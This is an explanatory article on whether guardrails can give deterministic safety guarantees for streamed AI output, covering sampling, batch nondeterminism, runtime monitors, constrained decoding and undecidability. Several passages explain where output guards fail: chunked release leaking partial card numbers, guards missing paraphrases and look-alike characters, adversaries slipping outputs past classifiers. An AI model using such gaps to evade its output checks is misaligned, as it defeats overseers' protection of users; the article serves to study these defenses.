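# Whether Deterministic Safety Guarantees Are Achievable for Generative AI Output Delivered in Real Time

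## What would a guarantee about streamed AI output be?

Generative AI systems produce text, images and computer code on request. Large language models, the best known of these systems, write their answers in small pieces, and many products show each piece to the user as soon as it is generated. Companies that deploy these systems usually add guardrails, which are programs that inspect the output and block whatever a rule forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon or another person's medical records. Guardrails make mistakes, so people who build, buy or regulate these systems want to know whether a supplier could ever promise more than a low error rate. The strongest such promise is a deterministic guarantee, which permits no errors on any output covered by its stated assumptions. A probabilistic guarantee permits errors, but only below a stated rate and under stated assumptions about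 how cases arise.

### How a language model writes

A language model works with tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. Its vocabulary is a fixed list, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step the model takes in the whole context (the user's request, the operator's instructions, the answer so far) and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

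p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here T is the temperature, a setting normally near 1. A small program called the decoder then picks one token and appends it to the context, and the cycle repeats.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy case of a customer-service agent with only four possible next tokens. At a temperature (T) of 1, the scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 0.637 for looking up the order, 0.202 for escalating the case, 0.142 for asking a question and 0.019 for denying the request. The decoder picks a token by drawing a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1, an interval divided among the tokens according to their probabilities. With the same model and the same input, about one draw in fifty denies the request. The chance of denial rises to 0.079 at T = 2 and falls to 0.001 at T = 0.5. At "temperature zero", the decoder normally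 skips the draw and takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

Softmax never yields exactly zero, so under plain sampling every token remains possible at every step, however unlikely. Some decoders keep only the most probable candidates, but they select by likelihood rather than harm. No one could certify a model by reading through its possible answers, because there are too many. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of twenty tokens.

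### Why release is final

Each token depends on the ones before it, so a long answer takes many steps, and without streaming the user waits for all of them. Streaming avoids this wait by showing the output in pieces while the model generates the rest. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, a documentation page for the company's guardrail software, says that by default every check finishes before the user sees anything. In streaming mode, the user sees text immediately while the output checks run, and the page warns that forbidden content "may briefly appear before guardrails trigger". OpenAI recommends streaming for low-risk uses where speed matters, and waiting for the checks where a lapse would be serious.

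An application can delete a sentence from the screen, but the reader has already read it and may have copied it. If the recipient is another program, it may already have run the command. The point that matters is the release boundary, the moment when a piece of output passes to the recipient and can no longer be withheld. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) observes that a guard that detects a forbidden pattern just after releasing the piece that completed it cannot recall that piece, so even a correct detection comes too late to prevent the release.

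A guarantee about streamed text has to cover when the guard gives its verdict as well as the verdict itself. It also has to hold with less evidence, because the guard has only the prefix, the part of the output produced so far, when text is released. OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* warns developers that partial answers "may be more difficult to evaluate". A product can release text token by token, sentence by sentence or only when the answer is complete, and each choice adds some delay.

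### The two useless guards

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines these terms formally. A policy is any set of forbidden outputs, and everything outside the set is permitted. A guard is a program that takes a prompt and an output, always finishes, and returns "block" or "pass". It is sound if it blocks every forbidden output that the model can produce, on every prompt. It is permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it is both sound and permissive.

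Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A guard that blocks everything is sound for any policy and takes one line of code. A supplier who promises that forbidden text will never reach a customer could therefore keep that promise by switching the product off. Permissiveness alone is just as easy, because a guard can pass everything.

The promise is informative only if the supplier also says what still gets through. The fullest account is that the guard is exact, meaning it blocks every forbidden answer and no permitted ones. A buyer might accept a sound guard, which blocks every forbidden answer but also some permitted ones, if the supplier can say which permitted answers it blocks or how many. Whether an exact guard exists depends on the policy, and Amer and colleagues prove that for some policies about meaning or effect, no exact guard exists.

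### Three meanings of "deterministic"

Take an assistant that answers questions about medicine doses, under a policy that forbids stating any daily dose above the maximum in a hospital's table. Someone who calls this system deterministic might mean any of these:

- **Reproducible generation:** the same request always yields the same output.
- **A consistent guard:** the same text always gets the same verdict.
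- **A deterministic guarantee:** no dose above the maximum ever crosses the release boundary.

The guarantee does not follow from having reproducible output and a consistent guard. Suppose the table allows 40 mg of some drug, and the model's most probable answer to a question is "400 mg". With greedy decoding on reproducible hardware, everyone who asks that question gets 400 mg, whereas random sampling would have given some of them the right figure. A guard that searches for the string "400 mg" would block it every time, but would also consistently pass "0.4 g", which is the same dose.

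The guarantee does not require reproducible generation. A model can sample every token at random, and the guarantee still holds if a sound guard checks the output before release. Even the guard can be partly random. A guard that always blocked forbidden text and randomly blocked some permitted answers would still be sound, though it would frustrate users.

Reproducibility is useful for testing, where it provides evidence about a system's behaviour rather than a guarantee of safety. Hydari and Iqbal recommend greedy or seeded runs (a seed fixes the stream of pseudo-random numbers) for finding out whether a change in behaviour came from the prompt, the software or the model, and for replaying an incident afterwards.

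### Why identical requests get different answers

Identical requests often get different answers even with random sampling switched off. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers that results at temperature 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic".

A common explanation starts with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. According to this explanation, graphics processors (GPUs) run many calculations in parallel and add the results in the order they finish.

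Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, accepts the part about rounding and rejects the rest. Repeating the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU gave the same result to the last bit. But a server processes many users' requests together in a batch whose size depends on the load, and the low-level GPU routines, called kernels, add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, it can swap their ranks, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different token.

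The laboratory sent one request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature zero to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

The remedy was a set of batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. But in a separate speed test on a smaller model, the kernels increased the running time from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with a better attention routine.

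Later work has mostly addressed this loss of speed. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM-42* that the serving programs vLLM and SGLang have both adopted batch-invariant computation, and they measured a throughput loss of 24 to 36 percent in offline runs on SGLang. In one test with eleven simultaneous requests, requiring reproducible output for a single request cut the speed of the whole batch by 56 percent, because all eleven had to go through the slower kernels. LLM-42 instead generates tokens with the fast kernels, recomputes a fixed-size window of recent tokens in a fixed order, and discards everything after the first mismatch. In the same test it came within 3 percent of full speed. The user receives tokens only after the recomputation, so this scheme already holds text back at the release boundary, though for reproducibility rather than safety.

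The fix has limits. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, define batch invariance for one fixed hardware and software environment, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs can also alter answers. A provider may also put a new model behind an old name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes, and no kernel can prevent that. Batch invariance is also easy to lose. AI agents now write many GPU kernels, and of the 83 published ones to which Bao and colleagues' test applied, 19 violated batch invariance.

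Image generators are further behind on reproducibility. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt and seed the same for six text-to-image models and compared each picture made alone with the same picture made in a batch. The two nearly always differed, sometimes in their whole structure, although repeating any run exactly produced a bit-for-bit identical picture. The researchers know of no equivalent fix that anyone has evaluated for such models.

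This matters a little for safety. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation in token probabilities and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model is closest to undecided. Some of those near-even choices are between refusing a harmful request and complying with it. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, looked for cases in which batching alone switched a model between refusing and complying. An automated scorer reported changes in 0.51 percent of safety cases. A single reviewer then checked 63 candidates manually and rejected 46, mostly refusals in different words, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16 percent. Across fifteen models, changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81.

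Kadadekar then reran 55 cases that the scorer had flagged on three small models. Standard vLLM reproduced the change in 22 of them, and the batch-invariant mode in none. The result is good evidence about the mechanism, but it doesn't measure how often such changes occur, because only flagged cases were rerun. Zero changes also means only that each prompt now gets the same answer every time, so if that answer complies with a harmful request, the model will always comply.

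### What each kind of guarantee buys

An engineer who wants a deterministic guarantee for the dose assistant will narrow the output until a program can check it. For example, the assistant may be allowed to give a dose only by filling in a field with a whole number of milligrams per day, which the guard compares with the limit in the table. The guarantee is then that no released dose field exceeds the limit in the table. It covers every request, including those from someone trying to break it, as long as all dose fields pass through the guard and the comparison comes before release. That last condition is easy to get wrong on a stream. For the drug with a limit of 40 mg, a guard might release "40" as soon as it arrives, before the next token, "0", makes the dose 400 mg.

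The guarantee also says nothing about the text around the field. "Take twice your usual amount" contains no number to compare.

Another developer lets the assistant write freely, trains a classifier to recognise excessive doses in any wording, and measures how often it fails. This supports a probabilistic guarantee that at most one answer in 10,000 states an excessive dose, for questions that arise in the same way as the test questions. This guarantee does cover wordings such as "twice your usual amount" and "0.4 g". But at a million answers a month, it allows an average of up to 100 excessive doses, and it doesn't rule one out for any particular patient.

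The guarantee also depends heavily on its assumption about how questions arise. Amer and colleagues show that if an adversary is behind a fraction α of uses and gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and each such output does damage of at least λ, then the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, whatever the guard's average error on ordinary traffic. In the dose example, if one user in a thousand is hostile and succeeds half the time, that alone produces five excessive doses per 10,000 answers, five times the promised rate, without any change in the classifier.

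So the deterministic guarantee is stronger on narrower ground, and a hospital could reasonably want both.

### Obeying the rule and being safe

Both guarantees are relative to a written rule. Suppose the table lists adult maximums and the user is asking about a child. The field shows 40 mg, and the guard passes it because it is within the table's limit. The guard has enforced its policy exactly, but the child gets an overdose because the policy was wrong for the patient.

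Frost proves that a guard for streamed text makes the decision its specification calls for at every release point, however the text is split, and a test on 101,653 cases found no mismatch. The paper describes this result as conformance to a policy, "not evidence of semantic safety or policy completeness". Any deterministic guarantee should include a similar statement of what it does not establish.

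A rule can also do harm through what it blocks. Amer and colleagues argue against assuming that withholding an answer is harmless, since the answer might have contained a warning or a remedy. They raise this as a possibility to examine and do not claim to have observed a filter doing it. For example, if the dose table lists routine maximums and a doctor treating a poisoning needs a much larger emergency dose, a sound guard will withhold the correct answer. No proof about the guard would reveal the problem, because the guard would be doing what its specification requires.

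## Which rules can be enforced exactly on text that cannot be taken back?

Computer security had a theory of this problem before language models existed. Computers often run unvetted programs, so a monitor checks each step before the program takes it and halts the program if the step is forbidden. The monitor has no information about later steps and cannot reverse earlier ones. A guard on streamed text has the same two limits at the release boundary.

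### Monitors that can only stop the stream

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider derived three conditions that a rule must meet for such a monitor to enforce it. First, whether a run of the program complies must depend on that run alone. Second, once a run has broken the rule, every continuation must break it too, because the program might stop before any later repair. Third, every violation must show after a finite number of steps, so that there is a particular step for the monitor to stop. A rule that meets all three conditions is called a safety property, a technical term that has nothing to do with harm. For example, "never print the letter q" is a safety property.

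For finite texts, the second condition amounts to prefix-closure, which means that every prefix of a permitted text is also permitted. So once a text breaks the rule, adding more text cannot make it permitted.

Access control meets the conditions because once a program has opened a forbidden file, nothing it does later can undo the violation. The rule that no user waits forever for a resource does not meet them, because any wait so far might still end. Schneider notes that a fixed maximum waiting time turns this rule into a safety property, because a violation can then be detected when the time runs out.

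Rules about information flow fail the first condition, and adding a deadline does not change that. Whether a program leaks a secret depends on what it would have printed if the secret had been different. For the same reason, a guard that reads only one answer cannot check a rule that a chatbot's answers must not depend on the user's ethnicity.

Schneider also showed how to build the monitors, which he called security automata. A security automaton has a set of states and a list of the steps it accepts in each state. To forbid a program from sending messages after it has read a file, the automaton needs two states. It starts in the first, where it accepts every step. A file read moves it to the second, where it accepts every step except sending. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor halts the program.

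### A card number and a dose

The rule "never output a card number", read as forbidding any run of sixteen digits, is a safety property because the violation occurs at the sixteenth digit and nothing written afterwards can remove it. A guard can enforce this rule exactly with an automaton that counts the digits in the current run and has no transition for a sixteenth.

The guard still protects less than a cardholder might expect. If a sixteen-digit card number arrives in chunks of four, the guard releases the first three chunks, because twelve digits break no rule, and withholds the fourth. The four missing digits leave 10,000 possibilities, which the card number's check digit cuts to 1,000. Shops often print the last four digits on receipts, so a reader who also has such a receipt for the card has the whole number.

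A stricter rule, such as one that forbids more than six digits in a row, would reveal less. Schneider points out that a monitor for a stricter rule also enforces the original one, but may stop executions that the original permits. The six-digit limit would block many phone numbers and order numbers.

A small change in wording can also make a rule impossible to enforce exactly. Suppose a company uses seventeen-digit parcel numbers, so its rule forbids only runs of exactly sixteen digits. The first sixteen digits of a parcel number break this rule, but the full number complies. A guard that has to decide at the sixteenth digit, before a seventeenth can appear, will either block parcel numbers or let forbidden sixteen-digit runs through.

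The same defect is easier to see in the rule "Every dose is followed by its maximum." The text "Take 20 mg" breaks this rule, but if it continues to "Take 20 mg; the maximum is 40 mg", it obeys the rule.

In *Layer Order Semantics for Automata-Based Cybersecurity*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) study the chain of filters that a web request passes through, but their theorem covers any rule that a finite automaton can check. They prove that an enforcer that passes text on as it arrives can be sound (never releasing a forbidden text) and leave permitted texts unchanged if and only if the rule is prefix-closed, meaning that every prefix of a permitted text is also permitted. To see why the rule must be prefix-closed, suppose a text u is forbidden but a longer text uv is permitted. The enforcer must pass u on as it arrives, because the text might continue as uv. But if the text ends at u, the enforcer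 has released a forbidden text.

Alpay and Alpay's example, which requires every risk event to have a later challenge such as a request for identification, has the same structure as the dose rule. An automaton can check a finished log for this by storing only whether a risk event still lacks its challenge, but the rule is impossible to enforce faithfully as events arrive.

Alpay and Alpay take "leaves alone" to mean that permitted sequences pass without suppression, rewriting or delay. The proof depends on the ban on delay, because an enforcer that may wait can avoid the contradiction by holding u back until v arrives.

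### Holding text back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, treated monitors as editors. An edit automaton can halt a program, suppress one of its actions or insert a new one. They required it to be sound and transparent. Transparency, the counterpart of permissiveness for a monitor that can edit, means that a permitted sequence comes out unchanged, or at least with the same meaning.

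If a monitor must pass on each permitted action before it considers the next, and the program can produce any sequence of actions, then being able to suppress or insert actions does not let the monitor enforce more rules. It can enforce the safety properties and no others. Once it alters a sequence at the point where the rule is broken, it can no longer pass on any permitted continuation of that sequence unchanged.

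A monitor can enforce more rules if it does not have to act in lockstep with the program. Two years later, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker analysed such a monitor in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. It suppresses a series of actions while the program carries on as if they had happened, then inserts them all once the series has become valid. Database transactions work in a similar way. For programs that may run forever, the method can enforce what they call renewal properties, under which an endless run is valid if and only if it is valid at infinitely many points along the way. For runs that end, it can enforce every rule that an algorithm can check, provided that doing nothing is valid.

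A chatbot's answer always ends, so a guard that may hold text back can enforce the dose rule. It holds the dose and everything after it until the maximum arrives, then releases the whole passage. If the answer ends first, the guard never releases the dose. The same method fixes the card-number guard. By holding each run of digits until the run ends, that guard can tell a card number from a parcel number and never reveals twelve digits of a card. Some rules require holding only a few digits, and others perhaps several sentences. Some require holding the whole answer, which means the product is no longer streaming.

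Inserting text can shorten the wait. Ligatti and colleagues describe a cable car whose passengers must show a ticket before or after boarding, where showing it twice does no harm. A monitor can enforce this rule by inserting a ticket check whenever someone boards. Similarly, a dose guard could look up the maximum in the hospital's table and release it together with the dose. If the model then also states the maximum, the reader sees it twice, so the guard is transparent only if repetition counts as leaving the meaning unchanged.

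The hospital could also reverse the rule, so that no dose appears before its maximum. This version is prefix-closed, so a guard that can only stop the stream can enforce it exactly.

### Steps that take effect at once

A monitor can hold back only actions that can be delayed. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and then acts on the reply. The monitor cannot hold back the email until it sees what the program does next, because the reply comes only after the email is sent.

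*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) develops a theory of this situation for AI agents that call tools, such as an assistant that sends email and transfers money. A gate inspects each proposed action and must allow, block or replace it before it takes effect. One example rule caps the total that the agent may send to any recipient in a day, and another forbids all sending after the user has revoked access.

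Ray's Theorem 1 concerns gates built as automata with a finite number of states, some registers for data such as names, and counters such as the running total for each recipient. For any rule that permits at least one output, a sound and transparent gate of this type exists if and only if the rule is a safety property and an automaton of the same type can recognise its good prefixes, which are the sequences that can still be continued in a way that satisfies the rule. If the gate can be any program, the second condition becomes that some algorithm can decide which prefixes are good. For some rules about meaning or effect, no such algorithm exists. Amer and colleagues prove a matching result for monitors of running programs.

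One direction of the proof constructs a gate that runs the automaton for recognising good prefixes and blocks any action that would produce a bad one.

For the other direction, suppose a rule is not a safety property. Then there is an endless forbidden sequence whose every finite part is also the beginning of some permitted sequence. If the gate receives this sequence one action at a time, what it has seen at each step could be the beginning of a permitted sequence, so transparency requires it to allow the action. It therefore allows the entire forbidden sequence and is not sound. The second condition holds because the sequences the gate lets through unchanged are the good prefixes, which makes the gate itself the recogniser.

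Ray's counterexample is the rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation. After a payment, the rule has not yet been broken, because a confirmation could still come. If the gate allows the payment and no confirmation comes, it has allowed a violation that it cannot reverse. If it blocks the payment, it has interfered with an agent that was about to confirm. An edit automaton would hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but that assumes the payment can wait. Letting the gate replace actions does not enlarge the class of enforceable rules, and Ray shows that letting it choose randomly does not extend enforcement beyond safety properties either.

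The theorem assumes some facts are known. Checking a cap on transfers takes only arithmetic. But another of Ray's rules forbids emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, and the theorem covers that rule only if every email is correctly classified as containing personal data or not. In practice the classifier is fallible, so the guarantee becomes statistical.

Both theories apply to streamed text. Before a sentence crosses the release boundary, it has had no effect, so a guard can hold it, as an edit automaton would. After that, the sentence cannot be taken back, like Ray's payment.

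### A monitor in production

The guard that Frost proved correct at every release point runs in a commercial product. Its policy is a list of pattern pairs. A pair triggers a block when both of its patterns have appeared in the text so far, in any order and at any distance. If two pairs complete at the same time, the block gets the label of the one listed first. A block ends the stream.

The patterns are regular expressions, a standard notation for simple text patterns, limited to a small set of features that behave identically in Python and TypeScript, the two languages in which the guard is written. Frost's monitor keeps an automaton for each pattern and updates it character by character, so it doesn't have to rescan the whole answer whenever a new chunk arrives. Rescanning only the last few hundred characters could miss matches, because a pattern may require two words on the same line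 with any amount of text between them.

The difficulty lies at the end of the prefix. A pattern for the whole word "cat" matches a text that ends in "cat", but the match disappears if the next character is "s". Frost calls such a match provisional. A match that no later text can remove is stable, and the monitor stores only stable ones permanently. The paper's worked example uses a pair consisting of the whole words "color" and "shape":

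| Chunk | Text so far | "color" | "shape" | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | color | provisional match | no match | release |
| "s " | colors | no match | no match | release |
| "color " | colors color | stable match | no match | release |
| "shape" | colors color shape | stable match | provisional match | withhold |

If the monitor had stored the first provisional match, it would have treated "colors" as "color" for the rest of the answer.

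The theorem is that this monitor makes the same decisions as the slow method of rescanning everything, at each chunk boundary up to the first block. This holds for every policy in the permitted notation, every text and every way of cutting the text into chunks. The proof shows, one character at a time, that each stored state gives the same answer as a fresh scan. Both methods combine these answers in the same way, so their decisions agree.

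The last row of the table shows a limit of this equivalence. The monitor blocks on "shape" even though the match is only provisional. If the model was about to write "shapes", the block is a false alarm when judged against the full text. Had "shapes" arrived as a single chunk, the monitor would have released it. The verdict on a text can therefore depend on where the chunks end, and the theorem guarantees only that the fast and slow methods reach the same verdict when the chunks are the same. Holding back the last word until the next character arrives would remove this dependence.

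The 101,653 test cases check the code rather than the theorem. Frost generated 10,000 texts and split each at random in ten ways. The remaining 1,653 cases came from 37 texts that should trigger a block, which Frost tested whole and split in two at every possible point. At each boundary, the test compared the Python monitor, the TypeScript monitor and the full rescan. Because the production policy is secret, a second campaign of 100,345 cases used a public stand-in for it. Neither campaign found a mismatch.

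Frost also timed the Python monitor against Python's own pattern matcher, rescanning the text at every chunk. These are median times for checking a whole answer of 16,384 characters, in milliseconds:

| Characters per chunk | Frost's monitor | Full rescans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.8 | 769.5 |
| 32 | 31.4 | 192.7 |
| 64 | 30.2 | 96.6 |
| 128 | 29.6 | 48.4 |
| 512 | 29.4 | 12.4 |

With 64-character chunks, the monitor's time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the answer, while the time spent rescanning grew roughly with the square of the length. Rescanning is faster for large chunks, because Python's matcher is highly optimised and has to run only a few times. Both methods take little time. Thirty milliseconds spread over an answer of more than 2,000 words is far below what a reader would notice, so computing time does not prevent exact enforcement of rules this simple.

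The guard is limited mainly by how simple its rules are. The production policy has four pattern pairs and misses paraphrases and look-alike characters from other alphabets. Frost presents the guard only as a small backstop. The evidence also comes from one company, whose founder wrote the paper, and nobody outside the company had reproduced the tests when the paper appeared.

### Constraining the model instead

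A guard waits for the model to write something and then judges it. Constrained decoding intervenes earlier, by removing forbidden tokens from the model's choices. The developer supplies a grammar, a formal description of every permitted output. The grammar usually describes a data format such as JSON, which programs use to exchange labelled values. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
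2. A checker finds the tokens after which the text could still grow into a complete output that the grammar permits.
3. The decoder sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to one.
4. The decoder picks a token from those that remain. It may end the output only when the text is complete.

*Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a grammar for sums such as "(1+2)+3". After "1", the checker keeps "+" because "1+2" is a permitted sum. It removes the closing bracket because no bracket is open. After "(1", it keeps the closing bracket.

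The rule "the output is valid JSON" is not prefix-closed, because an incomplete JSON object is invalid. The decoder instead enforces a prefix-closed rule at each step, "the text so far can still become valid JSON". When this rule forbids the model's most probable token, the decoder can choose another token instead of ending the answer.

A correct checker is hard to build because the model's tokens rarely line up with the grammar's units. A token may contain part of a unit, a whole one or several. Checking every token from scratch at every step would take seconds, so practical systems use shortcuts, which cause bugs. Bhat and colleagues describe earlier tests in which some optimised systems produced output that broke the grammar, others removed tokens they should have kept, and others never finished preparing even simple grammars.

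Their own contribution is a proof, checked by the proof assistant Lean, that their corrected version of the published algorithm GreatGramma keeps exactly the right tokens. While writing the proof, they found that the published version had a bug. With a pattern that permits "a", "aba", "ababa" and so on, it would let the output end after "ab".

The proof's most restrictive condition is that the grammar must ignore a separator, such as a space or line break, between units. This rules out some formats in which spacing affects meaning, possibly including the programming language Python. The proof also takes the machinery that represents the grammar as given, so it does not cover mistakes in translating the grammar into that machinery. One part of the verified program is exponentially slow because the researchers chose clarity over speed. Within those limits, the proof gives a deterministic guarantee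 about the form of an output, whatever the user asks.

Constrained decoding can help with the dose rule. Ligatti and colleagues show that a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce more than safety properties if some sequences never occur. If the grammar requires a maximum after every dose, the model cannot finish an answer that leaves out the maximum, so a guard could release the dose immediately, assuming the answer reaches its end.

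### When the output runs out of room

Even if a decoder ensures that the text so far can always be extended into a valid output, this often does not guarantee a complete answer, because nearly every system caps the number of tokens. The decoder can reach that limit halfway through an object. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) calls a constraint reliable if the text can always still become a valid output, and notes that most earlier work leaves maximum length out of the definition. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes a related failure, more common with smaller models, in which the model repeats itself endlessly within the grammar.

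In *TruncProof*, Kato and Tarashima (2026) tested constrained decoders on 100 tasks that asked two small models for JSON, with output limited to 1.1 times the length of the reference answer. Existing decoders produced valid JSON in only 1 to 36 percent of cases, mainly because the models used tokens on spaces and line breaks. TruncProof estimates at each step how many tokens the shortest valid ending would need, and blocks any next token that would leave too little room for it. Its output was valid in every case.

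With TruncProof, a model that is running out of room still closes every bracket, but it may leave out content to do so. With greedy decoding, the output matched the reference answer in 21 percent of cases on one model and 2 percent on the other. Exploring many continuations before choosing each token raised these figures to 58 and 41 percent, but made generation 11 to 20 times slower.

Diffusion language models, which fill in many positions at once instead of writing from left to right, need different methods. *Lookahead-then-Verify* reports that most grammar-based techniques do not work on them, and proposes one that does. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) presents a method that guarantees the output follows the rules, but only rules that a finite automaton can express. That excludes grammars with unlimited nesting, such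 as the full JSON grammar.

### Valid answers the model would not have chosen

Removing tokens one step at a time also changes how likely each valid answer is. Suppose a grammar permits only "20 mg" and "40 mg". The model starts with "4" with probability 0.9 and with "2" with probability 0.1. After "4", it nearly always continues to the forbidden "400 mg" and writes "40 mg" with probability 0.01. After "2", it writes "20 mg" with probability 0.9. Without constraints, the model therefore writes "20 mg" with probability 0.09 and "40 mg" with probability 0.009, making "20 mg" ten times as likely.

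Under constrained decoding, both first digits can lead to a valid answer, so the decoder blocks neither and picks "4" nine times in ten. The only valid answer starting with "4" is "40 mg", so the preference becomes nine to one for 40.

*AdapTrack* (2025) gives the general formula. For two valid outputs s and s′,

P_con(s) / P_con(s′) = [P(s) / P(s′)] × [Z(s′) / Z(s)]

where P is the model's own probability, P_con is the probability under constrained decoding, and Z multiplies together, over all the steps of an output, the total probability that the model gave to permitted tokens. Outputs that pass through steps where the model strongly favoured something forbidden have a small Z, and constrained decoding inflates them. In the example, Z is 0.01 for "40 mg" and 0.9 for "20 mg".

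For a dose assistant, this is worse than a loss of quality because it can hide an error. A model about to output 400 mg has probably made a mistake. A guard that blocked the answer would have left a record of the mistake, but the constrained decoder outputs a well-formed dose within the limit without alerting anyone.

One exact remedy is to let the model write freely, discard any invalid answer and try again, but this does not suit streaming because nothing can reach the user until an attempt is complete. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains that this method preserves the model's relative probabilities among valid answers but does not guarantee how many attempts it will take. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) makes the retries more efficient by using failed attempts to learn which beginnings to avoid. Correcting each step instead would require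 the probability that the text so far will end up valid, and *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* calls the exact computation intractable because it involves every possible continuation.

Another approach is to train the model until it rarely favours forbidden tokens. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning. It reports an average gain of 9.8 points for constrained greedy decoding across three tasks and three model sizes, with no added overhead when the model runs.

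### What a grammar leaves open

A tight grammar can also weaken the model's reasoning, because it leaves no room for intermediate steps. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a remedy in which the grammar leaves room for reasoning and constrains only the final answer. If the user can read the reasoning, most of the output is again free text.

Even formats with no room for reasoning usually contain free text somewhere. In Bhat and colleagues' example, the grammar fixes the names of three fields and permits only "C" or "F" as the temperature unit, but the city can be any string. One of Kato and Tarashima's test tasks describes a wireless access point with three fields, all of which accept any string. Such a field can contain a card number or an instruction to take twice the usual dose.

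When another program receives the output, valid syntax can make harm easier because the program will accept a well-formed command even if it deletes every patient record. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* warns that its method could help someone generate tool calls or database queries that are syntactically valid but malicious.

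## Why is there no exact guard for every rule about meaning or effect?

A grammar can guarantee that a database command is well formed, but a hospital cares more about what the command does. Suppose the hospital's assistant also writes small programs for staff to run, under the rule "never output a program that deletes a patient record". If the assistant can write any program, no guard can enforce this rule exactly, even if the guard can read the whole program before releasing it and take any finite time to reach a verdict.

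### Programs that no guard can sort

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, illustrates the difficulty with a short program. It checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, it deletes a record, which is the forbidden action. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so the program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. When the paper appeared, mathematicians had checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18 but had found neither a proof nor a counterexample. A guard's verdict on the program could be right by chance, but proving the verdict correct would have settled the conjecture.

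A proof of the conjecture would settle this one program and leave countless others. The general obstacle is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm answers this question correctly for every program. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a tester exists that always reports correctly whether a program stops on a given input.
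2. Write a program called Contrary. It takes the code of any program and uses the tester to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own code. Contrary then does the opposite: it runs forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever".
3. Give Contrary its own code. If the tester reports that Contrary stops, Contrary runs forever. If the tester reports that it runs forever, Contrary stops. The tester is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

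An exact guard for the hospital's rule would provide such a tester. We can take any program, block all its actions, and add a line at the end that deletes a patient record. The new program deletes a record if and only if the original program stops, so an exact guard would block it in exactly those cases. Since we can make these changes mechanically, the guard would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

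Anyone can confirm that a harmful program is harmful by running it in isolation until it deletes something. But a program that has deleted nothing after a thousand steps may still delete something at the next one. Pérez-Acle proves that no procedure can approve every safe program without also approving some harmful one. For two other rules, neither compliance nor violation can always be confirmed: a program's published output must not depend on a secret, and a program must eventually answer every request.

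### The theorem for any policy

Amer and colleagues turn this into a general result. A policy is decidable if some algorithm always gives the correct verdict on an output in finite time. They call a model full if every finite text is a possible output. Their Theorem 1 has two parts, both for full models:

- Every decidable policy has an exact guard, and no undecidable policy has one.
- Under an undecidable policy, any guard makes infinitely many errors. If it is sound, it blocks infinitely many permitted texts, and if it is permissive, it lets infinitely many forbidden texts through.

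If the policy is decidable, the guard can simply run the algorithm that decides it. For the other direction, suppose an exact guard exists. It then yields an algorithm for deciding whether any text is forbidden:

1. Run the model on one combination of prompt and random seed after another until it outputs the text. Because the model is full, the search always ends.
2. Give the guard that prompt and the text.
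3. Take the guard's verdict as the answer.

The search is needed because a guard may take the prompt into account, and an exact guard only has to be correct on outputs the model can produce for that prompt. The search would be extremely slow, but decidability doesn't limit running time.

Every guard for an undecidable policy misjudges infinitely many texts. If it misjudged only a finite number, such as a thousand, an engineer could add a list of those texts with the correct verdicts and make the guard exact, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. A company that corrects its guard after each incident will therefore never remove every error, though it may well make errors rarer.

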